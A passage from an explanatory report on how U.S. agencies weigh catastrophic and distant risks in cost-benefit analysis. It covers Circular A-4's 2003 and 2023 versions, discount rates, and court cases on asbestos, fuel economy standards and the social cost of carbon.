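| $26 billion | 7.5% | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| $50 billion | 10% | 0.24 | 0.075 |

Stewart and Mueller concluded that the scanners would be worth the money only if terrorists mounted more than one attack every two years from U.S. airports. They considered that implausible because such attempts were rare and it is hard to bring down an airliner with a bomb small enough to hide on the body. The two best-known attempts, by the shoe bomber in 2001 and the underwear bomber in 2009, support their view, since both began at European airports and both bombs failed.

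A defender of the rule could reply that scanners may deter people who would otherwise have tried an attack, so a low number of attempts partly reflects the security already in place. The defender could also point out that the result depends heavily on the inputs. With TSA's lower cost estimate, the largest loss and the largest risk reduction, the scanners need to face only one attack every thirteen years to break even, which is far easier to defend. Stewart and Mueller's objection is therefore strong at their own cost estimate but much weaker at TSA's.

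This kind of argument is possible because terrorists have attacked aircraft before, so anyone can compare the break-even rate with the record. For an unprecedented disaster, the agency has to find other evidence, and the risk reduction it has to show depends on the starting probability. In the earlier example, the rule has to remove 77 percent of the risk to break even if the accident's yearly probability starts at 1 in 1,000, but only about 8 percent if it starts at 1 in 100.

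### Farber's proposals for deep uncertainty

Economists use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can assign probabilities with reasonable confidence. Farber, a law professor, thought the 2003 circular treated such situations as an afterthought. He wanted OMB to tell agencies about more rigorous methods than a qualitative discussion of scenarios.

Farber begins with how people react to unknown odds. In a classic experiment, one urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another holds the two colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both choices, since the urn cannot be both less than half red and less than half blue. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and some consider it irrational. Farber thinks it often makes sense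 outside the laboratory. If two models of a danger give completely different answers, the experts probably do not understand the danger, and the truth may be something neither model includes.

One family of methods weights each model by its probability of being right, then adjusts for the decision maker's dislike of not knowing which model is right. This works well when the analyst knows all the candidate models, but is much less useful when nobody can say how likely each model is or whether the list is complete.

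Farber's preferred tool is simpler. Under the α-maxmin rule, the decision maker takes a weighted average of the worst and best plausible outcomes:

value = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

The weight α runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist. Farber gives the example of two models, one predicting an expected harm of $1 billion and the other $10 billion, with no way to tell which is right. Leaving aside risk aversion within each model, an official who chooses an α of 0.5 would treat the harm as $5.5 billion, and one who chooses 0.8 would treat it as $8.2 billion. A safety measure that cost $6 billion and removed all the harm would be worthwhile for anyone whose α was above about 0.56.

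Farber likes the method because it needs only simple arithmetic and presents the value judgment to the officials who should make it. They have to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be. The weakness is that the choice of cases can determine the result. If somebody persuades the agency to raise the worst case from $10 billion to $1 trillion, the $6 billion measure passes for any α above 0.005. For a possible catastrophe, most of the argument would therefore be about which worst case to consider, which the formula doesn't help decide. An agency would also struggle to explain to a court why it chose an α of 0.6 rather than 0.5.

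Another option is robust decision making, a technique developed by researchers at RAND, a policy research organization. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of assumptions and look for a policy that performs acceptably under most of them. They then identify the conditions in which the policy fails, redesign it and repeat the process. This way, they don't have to choose one probability or one worst case. But the technique requires considerable staff time and a model of how the danger works, which an agency may not have for a new technology.

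Farber does not think any of these methods is right for every rule. His most practical proposal, which he takes from environmental law, is about how agencies should report what they do not know. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality adopted a rule for environmental impact statements that applied when an agency could not obtain important information (CEQ 1986). The agency had to disclose the gap, explain why it mattered, summarize the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. This duty covered low-probability catastrophic effects, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis.

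Farber pointed out that agencies and courts were already familiar with this language. The council withdrew its regulations in 2025, so agencies can no longer cite the rule as a current requirement. Agencies can still follow the same steps, which would help them give the reasoned explanation that *State Farm* requires.

### The 2023 revision

Biden's OMB published a draft of the new circular in April 2023 and the final version on November 9. Three of the changes matter most for catastrophic risks.

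The first concerned future generations. A footnote in the draft suggested that an agency assessing a rule against a catastrophe could count the long-run effects on later generations as well as the immediate effects. The footnote probably remained in the final version, since the section-by-section comparison in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) records no deletion. The paper also reports that OMB strengthened the instruction on time frames, so that an agency should extend its analysis far enough to capture all the benefits and costs that could affect the decision. OMB lowered the discount rate as well, which gives those distant effects more weight.

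OMB also widened the geographical scope of the analysis, allowing agencies to count effects on U.S. strategic interests and, in some cases, on noncitizens living abroad. An agency that took a global view still had to provide a separate estimate for U.S. citizens and residents, unless it was impractical to separate the two. Suppose a laboratory safety rule reduced the yearly chance of a pandemic by 1 in 100,000, and the pandemic would kill 1 million Americans and 20 million people elsewhere. At $13 million a life, the American deaths avoided are worth $130 million a year. If the agency valued all lives equally, the worldwide total would be $2.73 billion. The case for the global view rests partly on U.S. self-interest, since Americans are safer if other governments also count the harm their laboratories could do abroad.

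Third, the new circular dropped the presumption of risk neutrality and recommended certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a risk-averse person would accept in place of an uncertain outcome. People who buy fire insurance, for instance, pay more than their expected loss because a dollar is worth more to them after a fire than before it. The circular measured this effect with the elasticity of marginal utility, which it set at 1.4. At that value, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 2.6 times as much to them.

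A 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would destroy 90 percent of a society's consumption has an expected loss of 0.9 percent of consumption. With normal consumption set at 1 and an elasticity of 1.4, the utility of consumption c is −c^(−0.4) / 0.4, so the certainty equivalent depends on the average value of c^(−0.4).

1. Without the catastrophe, c is 1 and c^(−0.4) is also 1. With it, c is 0.1 and c^(−0.4) is about 2.512.
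2. The average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2.512, or about 1.0151.
3. The sure level of consumption that gives the same average is 1.0151^(−2.5), or about 0.963.

The society would accept a guaranteed loss of about 3.7 percent of its consumption, or four times the expected loss, to eliminate the risk. The adjustment is small for modest losses and grows quickly as losses become more severe.

| Loss if the event happens (1% chance) | Expected cost | Certainty-equivalent cost | Ratio |
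|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of consumption | 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.79% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.90% | 3.7% | 4.1 |
| 99% | 0.99% | 12.1% | 12 |

The estimated cost also depends on the elasticity. *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023), a commentary on the draft, notes that Britain uses 1.3 and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy uses 1. For the 90 percent loss, those values give costs of 3.2 and 2.3 percent of consumption, while an elasticity of 2 would give 8.3 percent. OMB defended 1.4 as based on a comprehensive and up-to-date survey of the research.

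For most regulated disasters, however, certainty equivalents change very little. At $13 million a life, an accident that kills 10,000 people causes a loss of $130 billion, less than 1 percent of what Americans consume in a year. If the whole country shared that loss evenly, the adjustment would raise the example rule's benefit from $65 million to about $65.3 million. Losses that fall heavily on a few people would call for a larger adjustment, although the value of a statistical life already reflects what individuals will pay to reduce their own risk.

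At the other extreme, if an event would reduce consumption to zero, utility falls without limit, and a society following the formula would give up everything it has to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that event. An agency could not apply the formula to human extinction without setting some floor.

The adjustment also doesn't resolve uncertainty about the probability of the catastrophe. If the true probability were 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the certainty-equivalent cost would fall from 3.7 percent of consumption to about 0.04 percent. A hundredfold disagreement among experts about the probability affects the estimate far more than a fourfold adjustment for risk aversion.

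The draft's advice on break-even analysis was more useful for that problem. Under that advice, an agency that could estimate the damage from a catastrophic event, but not how much a rule would change its probability, could report how much the rule would have to reduce that probability for its benefits to exceed its costs. *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* described this as a practical approach, because reviewers might reject direct estimates of the probability of human-made catastrophes as too speculative.

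### The dispute over the revision

Some supporters thought the revision did not go far enough. Farber had argued in 2022 that leaving out catastrophes because nobody can quantify them precisely could seriously skew an analysis. Alasdair Phillips-Robins also called for explicit guidance on catastrophic risk. In *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) welcomed the draft's footnote but noted that the main text told agencies to count important effects "likely to result" from a rule, and a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance is not likely in the ordinary sense. They asked OMB to clarify that the phrase covers catastrophic threats of very low probability.

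They also wanted a minimum time frame for every analysis and more help with choosing between conflicting models, which the draft covered mostly in a footnote. Another proposal would have required the fullest White House review for every rule that might affect catastrophic risk, on the ground that such a rule could materially affect public health or safety whatever its annual cost. The review would then have covered low-cost rules with serious consequences, but it would also have delayed many useful precautions. It would not have addressed the failure to propose rules at all, which Livermore regards as the larger problem.

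Critics worried more about the circular's standing. Susan Dudley, who headed OIRA under President George W. Bush, commented on the draft in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley 2025). She feared that the changes would make the circular less neutral and that a less neutral document would not last. The 2003 text had served two Republican and two Democratic presidents, and it was useful to regulators partly because opponents could not easily dismiss it as a way to reach one side's preferred results. Partly for continuity, *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (Viscusi 2025) favoured keeping the old 3 percent discount rate, so that readers could compare new analyses with earlier ones.

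The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a pro-market advocacy group, objected to the chapters on uncertainty and distribution. In both, OMB used the same elasticity of 1.4, first to allow for risk aversion and then to give extra weight to benefits and costs that fall on poorer people. At that value, a dollar for someone with half the typical income could count as about $2.60. The weights were optional, and agencies still had to publish the traditional estimate, but they could treat the weighted figure as their main result.

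One can accept one use of the elasticity and reject the other. People show that they dislike risk when they buy insurance, so an agency that allows for this dislike is following preferences the public already has. Weighting by income requires judging how much one person's gain should count against another's loss, and many people think elected officials should make that judgment openly. OMB included both changes in the same revision, so keeping the less controversial one depended on keeping the more controversial one.

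OMB took public comment on the draft and had nine outside experts review it. It made some changes in response, such as adding the mathematics of certainty equivalents, and published a long explanation of its decisions alongside the final text (OMB 2023). *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* nevertheless describes the reviewers' advice as a consensus that OMB ignored.

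The fear about durability proved justified. The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024 and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025, so it governed final rules for less than two months before it was withdrawn. A new president can withdraw guidance whether or not it is sound, so the withdrawal is not evidence that risk aversion is bad economics. But an agency partway through a long analysis under the 2023 text would have had to redo parts of it.

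### Executive Order 14192 and the return to 2003

On January 31, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so in February. Trump had also revoked the Biden order that began the revision (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*). On April 8, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on federal programs. Because the White House now also reviews independent agencies' rules, the reinstated Circular A-4 should in practice guide financial regulators.

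The same order contains the ten-for-one requirement, under which agencies must also offset the costs of a new rule by eliminating the costs of old rules, to the extent the law permits. For fiscal year 2025, the total incremental cost of all new regulations, net of repeals, had to be significantly below zero.

The offset requirement may affect rules against catastrophes more than the change of circular does, because it is based on costs alone. An agency with a $100 million rule has to find $100 million in savings elsewhere, whether the rule prevents one expected death a year or a thousand. An agency that repeals a costly safeguard can use the savings to offset new rules even if the safeguard was worth having, although it still has to analyse the forgone benefits. The order exempts regulations on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration functions, and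 OMB's director can exempt other categories. The airport scanner rule would probably be exempt as a homeland security regulation, but a rule on chemical plants or laboratory safety might not be, even if the potential death toll were larger.

The return to the 2003 text removes the recommendation to use certainty equivalents, the footnote on catastrophes and future generations, and the advice to include some foreign effects in the main estimate. It does not prohibit agencies from analysing any of these.

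| Subject | 2003 text, in force again since February 2025 | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Risk neutral unless the agency explains otherwise | Risk averse, with an elasticity of 1.4 |
| Future generations | Suggested discussion of their interests | Same concern, with a note on catastrophes |
| Effects abroad | Reported separately | In the main estimate in some cases |
| Unknown probabilities | Scenarios and break-even analysis | Both, with a catastrophe as an example in the draft |

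An agency that wants to allow for risk aversion can therefore present the risk-neutral result first, add a certainty equivalent and explain why the potential loss is severe enough to call for one. It can report foreign deaths on a separate line. It can also extend the analysis far enough to cover the long-term effects of a disaster, and use Farber's methods to compare its scenarios. Justifying these choices takes more work than it did in 2024, because the agency can no longer cite the circular to support them.

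Courts give Circular A-4 limited weight because, like the order it is based on, it creates no enforceable rights. A company cannot have a rule struck down merely because the agency departed from the circular, and a poorly reasoned rule can be struck down even if the agency complied.

The circular can still influence a case indirectly. If an agency claims to have followed it but did not, or abandons a standard method without explanation, challengers can cite this as evidence of arbitrary reasoning. They could make this argument against the 2026 mercury repeal, in which EPA left health effects out of its totals, citing uncertainty. The 2003 circular deals with uncertainty through ranges, probability analysis and scenarios. A court could ask why EPA did not use these methods, even if it did not find that EPA had violated the circular.

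An agency that departs from risk neutrality faces the same kind of scrutiny. Choosing an elasticity is a policy judgment, and the agency can still cite the research behind the 2023 figure, but it must explain its choice in the record before it issues the rule. It must also persuade OIRA, which can return the draft solely because it finds the explanation inadequate.

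## Discounting distant harm: the asbestos ban and the social cost of carbon

The 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4 also disagree about how much a future loss is worth today. Companies often have to pay for a safety measure decades before it prevents any harm. To compare the two, an agency uses a discount rate, the yearly rate at which it reduces future costs and benefits to present values. For a loss of F dollars in t years and a discount rate of r, the formula is:

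present value = F / (1 + r)^t

At 3 percent, a $100 loss next year is worth about $97 today, and the same loss in 50 years about $23.

One reason to discount is that money can earn a return. Somebody who invests $52 billion at 3 percent will have $1 trillion in a century. If that money could make up for a $1 trillion loss, it would be wasteful to spend more than $52 billion today to prevent it. People are also impatient, and most would rather have $100 now than $100 next year, even without inflation. And people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar should matter less to them than it does to people today.

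Economists combine impatience and growing wealth in the Ramsey formula for the discount rate, r = δ + η × g, where δ is the rate of impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η is the elasticity of marginal utility, which OMB set at 1.4 in 2023. With no impatience and growth of 1.5 percent, the formula gives a rate of 2.1 percent. However, *Appropriate Discounting for Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes a vast literature with little agreement on the rate, or even on what analysts should discount.

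### Three, seven and two percent

The 2003 circular requires agencies to report results at both 3 and 7 percent. The Council of Economic Advisers (2017) explained that the right rate depends on whether a rule mainly affects consumption or capital. If companies pass the cost of a rule on in higher prices, shoppers consume less, and the lower rate applies. If companies cover the cost by investing less, the economy loses the return on that investment, which OMB put at 7 percent.

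OMB's 2023 revision replaced both with a default of 2 percent. Pizer and Prest (2025) attribute the lower figure to a fall in market interest rates since 2003 and to advances in research on discounting. OMB also replaced the 7 percent rate with the shadow price of capital. Under this method, an analyst first converts lost investment into the consumption it would have produced, then discounts everything at the same rate. If each dollar of lost investment would have produced consumption worth $1.20 today, the analyst counts it as a cost of $1.20. This is a better way to account for lost investment when benefits are distant, because it raises the cost by a fixed proportion, whereas a 7 percent rate shrinks the benefit further with every year.

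The draft had proposed a rate of 1.7 percent, and some of its expert reviewers objected to relying on one rate. Blomquist (2024), in *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4*, quotes Joseph Aldy, who thought a lower rate reasonable but wanted several rates to convey the uncertainty, and Cary Coglianese, who warned of a false sense of precision. Blomquist, also a reviewer, asked for at least one alternative because some people face much higher rates.

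OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* confirms that the return to the 2003 text restored the old pair of discount rates. OIRA uses only the 7 percent rate to keep the accounts for the ten-for-one order. It defends this partly by arguing that the choice of rate matters less there than in the analysis of a single rule, where benefits never arrive much before costs. A higher rate will therefore usually weaken the case for a single rule. However, the 2003 circular lets an agency also test a lower, positive rate if its rule has important effects on later generations.

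The table shows how much the choice matters. The last column gives how much spending $100 million today would have to reduce the probability of the more distant loss to be justified.

| Discount rate | $1 trillion loss in 10 years | $1 trillion loss in 100 years | Reduction needed for the loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $508 billion | $1.2 billion | 1 in 12 |
| 3% | $744 billion | $52 billion | 1 in 520 |
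| 2% | $820 billion | $138 billion | 1 in 1,380 |

Lowering the discount rate from 7 to 2 percent multiplies the present value of the loss in 100 years by about 120, but the present value of the loss in 10 years by only 1.6. For the nearer loss, the required reduction is 1 in 5,100 at 7 percent and 1 in 8,200 at 2 percent. If experts disagree tenfold about the chance of a disaster in the next decade or two, that disagreement therefore matters much more than any they could have about discounting. For a disaster a century away, the discount rate can matter more than the probability.

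The discount rate makes no difference in the earlier example, where a rule cost $100 million a year and prevented $65 million a year in expected deaths. Costs and benefits arise in the same years, so discounting shrinks both by the same proportion. The rate matters when people have to pay long before the danger arises, as they do with nuclear waste and carbon emissions.

### Why the rate falls for distant years

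The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) kept the discount rate at 2 percent through 2079 and then lowered it in steps, reaching 1.1 percent for 2164 to 2172. The rate falls because nobody knows what interest rates will be that far ahead. An analyst who is uncertain about the rate should average the present values that the possible rates produce, which gives a different answer from averaging the rates.

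Suppose the true discount rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent and will never change. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years is then worth either $370 billion or $7.6 billion today, for an average of $189 billion. The single rate that gives $189 billion is about 1.7 percent, well below the 3 percent midpoint. For a loss in 10 years the equivalent rate is 2.8 percent, and for a loss in 200 years it is about 1.4 percent. After a century, almost all of the average comes from the 1 percent case.

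The effect requires persistent uncertainty about the rate. If rates fluctuated from year to year around a known average, the high and low years would largely cancel out. OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for the rate, with no rate allowed to fall below zero. It then averaged the discount factors and calculated the yearly rates that matched. Under the resulting schedule, a $1 trillion loss 100 years after 2023 is worth about $152 billion, compared with $138 billion at a constant 2 percent. For a loss after 150 years, the values are $79 billion and $51 billion. Over a century, replacing a constant 2 percent with the declining schedule therefore matters much less than the choice between 2 and 7 percent. The 2003 circular mentions the same argument as a reason for using a lower rate across generations, but it contains no schedule.

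### The case for a zero rate

Some people would go further and not discount irreversible harm at all, because they think discounting treats later generations unfairly. At 3 percent, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now, and at 7 percent as much as 868. Impatience does not seem a good enough reason for this. A paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University points out that people prefer the present only while they are alive: "No one is impatiently waiting to be born." It concludes that the weight society gives to future consumption is most often an ethical question.

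The other reasons for discounting also fail for some disasters. A fund that grows to $1 trillion can compensate flood victims, but it cannot bring back an extinct species, and after human extinction nobody would be left to spend it. The argument that future people will be richer assumes that growth continues. If a catastrophe left people no richer than they are today, g would be zero, and the Ramsey formula would give a discount rate of zero unless it included an allowance for impatience.

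One difficulty with a zero discount rate is that it gives an infinite present value to a harm of $1 a year that continues forever. Preventing that harm would then justify any finite cost today. At 2 percent, the same harm has a present value of $50.

An agency could try to avoid this by discounting costs as usual and applying a zero rate only to deaths. But then it would always seem better to wait. If the agency invested its $100 million at 3 percent, it would have $1.9 billion in a century and could buy 19 times as much safety. If later lives count in full, waiting saves more lives, and the agency could make the same argument again in a century. This argument is much weaker for irreversible harm, because the larger fund is useless if the disaster happens first.

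A better reply is that most of the ethical objection is to discounting for impatience. An agency can leave out impatience and still discount for growth, which gives a rate of about 2 percent on the assumptions above. It can also list expected deaths year by year without discounting, so officials can see how much discounting removes. A zero rate is easiest to defend for a disaster that would end growth or that no amount of money could repair.

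### The asbestos ban

A federal appeals court considered whether to discount lives when it reviewed a ban on asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer and other lung disease. EPA had banned most asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work. The Toxic Substances Control Act allowed it to restrict chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk but required it to use the least burdensome adequate measure. EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 with discounting, and cost $450 million to $800 million.

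In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit vacated the asbestos ban, mainly because EPA had not calculated what milder measures would achieve. EPA had also refused to assess the dangers of substitutes, despite credible evidence that asbestos-free replacement brakes could cause more road deaths, and had adopted a new method of estimating exposure after the public hearings closed. Judge Jerry Smith then listed several objections to EPA's calculations to help the agency reconsider.

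EPA had published estimates that discounted only the costs and others that discounted both costs and lives. Smith preferred to discount both. He thought that discounting costs alone would skew the comparison, and that discounting neither would prevent EPA from recognizing that an immediate cost is worse than one it can postpone. This is a good argument for discounting costs and lives alike, but it does not show how high the rate should be.

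Smith also objected that EPA had discounted each death from the date of exposure to asbestos rather than the date of injury. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. If a worker breathes in the dust five years from now and falls ill 30 years after that, the worker's death counts as 0.86 of a life under EPA's method and 0.36 under Smith's, at a 3 percent discount rate.

Smith also objected that EPA had counted only the lives saved over the next thirteen years. Counting later ones would have increased the estimated benefits. EPA instead called them "unquantified benefits", then cited them to justify bans that otherwise looked far too expensive. Smith left the choice of period to the agency but thought thirteen years unreasonably short. At a 3 percent discount rate, a measure that saved one life every year forever would be worth about 33 lives today, and the first thirteen years would account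 for fewer than 11 of them. EPA could have extended the calculation and discounted the lives saved in later years.

Smith allowed that unquantified benefits can decide close cases, but said they were never meant as "a trump card" that could justify any cost. He objected that EPA had chosen not to estimate benefits it could have estimated. An agency that had tried and failed to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster would be in a better position, but it would still be relying mostly on an unquantified benefit, which Smith accepted as decisive only in close cases.

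Smith was harshest about the cost per life saved. EPA expected its ban on asbestos pipe to save three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each. Its ban on shingles would save about a third of a life for at least $23 million. Smith thought EPA's willingness to defend such spending showed that its economic review had been meaningless. Yet the ban as a whole cost only about $2 million to $5 million per life. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected deaths, and banning them was relatively cheap. Smith said the court would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban if the challengers had disputed only EPA's figures. The court examined each product separately, so an agency that combines several safety requirements in one rule should be ready to justify each one.

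The opinion is a weaker precedent for most other rules. The Toxic Substances Control Act required courts to look for substantial evidence, a test the Fifth Circuit considered stricter than arbitrary-and-capricious review. The Act also required EPA to choose the least burdensome measure, which few other statutes do. The decision still had a lasting effect on chemical regulation. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act a dead letter after EPA failed to ban asbestos. Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016, and in 2024 EPA banned the one form of asbestos still in commercial use.

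### Giving carbon no value

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit dealt with the opposite mistake, an agency giving an uncertain benefit no weight. In 2006, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had tightened fuel economy standards for light trucks to the point where the cost of saving more fuel equalled the benefit. It put a dollar value on fuel savings, crashes, noise and several air pollutants, but not on carbon dioxide, because it considered the published estimates too uncertain.

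The court accepted that NHTSA could use cost-benefit analysis, which the statute neither required nor prohibited. But an agency that did so could not "put a thumb on the scale" by undervaluing the benefits of stricter standards. NHTSA's lawyer insisted that the agency had assigned carbon no value rather than a value of zero, but the judges saw no difference. The lawyer had also conceded that the range of estimates began at $3 per ton of carbon, so the benefit was "certainly not zero".

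NHTSA had not explained why it considered the range extremely wide. Several commenters had recommended the same figure of $50 per ton, as had a National Academy of Sciences committee whose report NHTSA relied on for other parts of its analysis. NHTSA had also valued other uncertain benefits, such as energy security.

Counting carbon could have changed the result. The challengers' carbon values equaled 10 to 22 cents per gallon of gasoline. NHTSA expected the standards for 2011 trucks to save 2.8 billion gallons, so the omitted benefit was worth $280 million to $616 million before discounting. The agency had calculated a net benefit of $461 million for those trucks. One group estimated that a value of $50 per ton could raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon, whereas NHTSA's standards rose by only 1.5 miles per gallon over the whole period. The court ordered NHTSA to include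 a dollar value for carbon.

The same judges upheld another of NHTSA's decisions about uncertainty. A study suggested that cutting the weight of trucks over about 3,900 pounds would not reduce safety overall. NHTSA added a margin of roughly 1,000 pounds and considered weight reduction only for trucks above 5,000 pounds. The court found the question close but accepted the margin because NHTSA had explained where it came from.

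This reasoning would help someone challenge an agency for leaving a possible disaster out of its analysis. But the challengers in the carbon case had a range of published estimates that started above zero, including an average from 28 peer-reviewed studies. For a disaster that has never happened, the lowest credible estimate may be so close to zero that leaving it out makes no practical difference.

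### The social cost of carbon

The Obama administration created a standard estimate of the social cost of carbon in 2009, partly in response to the Ninth Circuit's decision. Rowell (2015) describes the social cost of carbon as an estimate, in dollars, of the global harm from each additional ton of carbon dioxide. To calculate it, analysts compare a projection of the climate and economy with another that includes a little more carbon dioxide. They estimate the extra damage in each future year and discount it to the present. The result depends on how they treat the chance of extreme damage and on the discount rate. EPA's 2023 estimates for a ton emitted in 2020 were $120 at a near-term rate of 2.5 percent, $190 at 2 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent.

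The economist Michael Greenstone, who helped develop the figure, told Alabama Public Radio (2016) that analysts have to trace the damage for up to a couple of hundred years. He thought it would be wrong to give up because this is difficult, since having no number amounts to setting the cost at zero. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned the same way.

The Seventh Circuit upheld the use of the social cost of carbon in *Zero Zone, Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Energy* (2016). The Department of Energy had set efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators under a statute that required the benefits to exceed the burdens, a more demanding test than the duty in *Michigan* to consider cost. Manufacturers argued that the department could not count environmental benefits and that the social cost of carbon was unreliable. The court rejected both arguments. The statute required the department to consider the need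 for national energy conservation, which the court took to include environmental benefits.

The manufacturers based their reliability argument on a letter from the Chamber of Commerce. In it, the Chamber complained that the government had not disclosed who produced the figure, that nobody had peer reviewed the models' inputs, and that the formulas for climate damage were arbitrary. The department acknowledged the limitations of the estimates, cited letters that supported them, and explained why it could still use them. The court found this response sufficient, although the department had not answered each point.

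The manufacturers also objected to comparing 30 years of costs with centuries of climate benefits. The department replied that it had counted only the emissions avoided during the period of its analysis, and had given each ton the full discounted value of the damage it would cause. The court accepted this reply, which would apply equally to a safety measure that people pay for today to prevent a disaster much later. It also let the department compare global benefits with national costs, because carbon emitted in the United States affects the whole world and the manufacturers had not identified any global costs that the department had left out.

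The only dispute about discount rates in *Zero Zone* was over how the department estimated refrigerator buyers' cost of capital. The court did not decide what rate an agency should use for harm to later generations.

The law firm Foley Hoag described the opinion as largely a recital of *Chevron* deference, so the court's reading of the statute may carry less weight since *Loper Bright*. But the judges wrote that they had "no doubt" about what Congress intended, which suggests they would have read the statute the same way without deferring to the agency. In accepting the carbon estimates, they relied on the ordinary deference that courts still give to an agency's technical judgments.

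A later attempt to block the figure before agencies applied it also failed. In *Louisiana v. Biden*, ten states obtained an injunction against the Biden administration's use of the estimates, but the Fifth Circuit suspended the injunction. The Supreme Court left that suspension in place on May 26, 2022 (Otum, Pujari and Kelsh, 2022, *Despite Carbon Cost Win, Biden Climate Plans Still At Risk*). The Fifth Circuit dismissed the case the following year because the states had not shown that the estimates themselves injured them.

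### The 2025 restrictions

Trump ended the common federal estimate on his first day back in office with Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the group that produced it and withdrew the group's work. Agencies had used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Detailed instructions followed on May 5, 2025, in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of OIRA, had been one of the challengers' lawyers in *Zero Zone*.

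Clark told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum. He said they should normally count only domestic effects and should not put a dollar value on the harm, even if an appeals court required them to estimate the quantity of emissions. He expected agencies to have to put a dollar value on it rarely, if ever, and in those cases they would follow the 2003 circular. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the Biden-era figure of $190 per ton. Later that month, the Council on Environmental Quality (2025) withdrew its interim guidance on greenhouse gases in environmental reviews, citing the same executive order.

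Clark's main justification was that the uncertainties are too great. He listed eight, including how far humans are changing the climate, how the economy will grow and which discount rate to use. He thought dollar estimates would mislead the public by setting highly uncertain figures against more concrete ones. NHTSA gave a similar reason in 2006, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it. Clark anticipated this problem and wrote that he knew of no Supreme Court decision that required agencies to quantify emissions or put a dollar value on them. He added that if an appeals court had read a statute to require it, agencies should ask the Justice Department about nonacquiescence, the practice of declining to follow an appeals court's ruling in other cases.

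An agency that follows the guidance still has to defend its rule in court. It would have explained itself more fully than NHTSA, which gave no reason for calling the range too wide. But it would still face the objection that it valued other uncertain effects, since forecasts of fuel prices and compliance costs also depend on guesses about growth and technology. Uncertainty about the discount rate is a particularly weak reason to give no value at all, because Circular A-4 already deals with it by requiring agencies to report results at two rates.

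The 2026 repeal of the tighter mercury limits is open to this objection because EPA counted the compliance savings but no longer put a dollar value on the climate effects. The challengers could cite the Ninth Circuit's decision, but their case is before the D.C. Circuit, which does not have to follow it.

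## Nuclear accidents and gas trains: probability and consequence in court

The challengers in the carbon case could cite published estimates of the harm. People who sue over nuclear waste or hazardous cargo often fear an accident that has never happened, and the agency's main defence is that such an accident will almost certainly never happen. Courts have had to decide how much evidence that defence needs, mostly in cases under an environmental statute rather than in disputes over cost-benefit analysis.

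### The environmental statute

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that significantly affects the environment. If the agency expects no significant effect, it can write a shorter environmental assessment and explain why. The Act does not dictate the agency's decision, so an agency that has properly studied a danger may still go ahead. Opponents have used the Act to challenge reactors, waste stores and a particle collider.

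Courts review these studies under the Administrative Procedure Act's arbitrary-and-capricious test, which they also apply to most safety rules. The subject is often similar too, since an agency studying a rare accident has to consider both how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Farber notes that decisions requiring a cost-benefit analysis often also require an environmental review.

NEPA cases do not control the review of a cost-benefit analysis. An agency usually loses a NEPA case because it failed to examine a harm, and it can fix the problem by examining it. An agency that defends a costly safety rule has to explain why preventing the harm is worth the money. If a court has said that a risk deserves study, the agency can cite this as a reason to consider the risk, but not as proof that the risk justifies any particular expense.

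### Two victories for agencies in 1983

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors. It drew up a table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of reactor fuel so that it would not have to repeat the analysis for every plant. The table assumed that nothing would escape from waste buried permanently in salt beds. The country had no permanent repository for reactor waste, so the commission had no record of leaks to check this assumption against. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the table did not show how uncertain its figures were, and a federal appeals court struck the table down.

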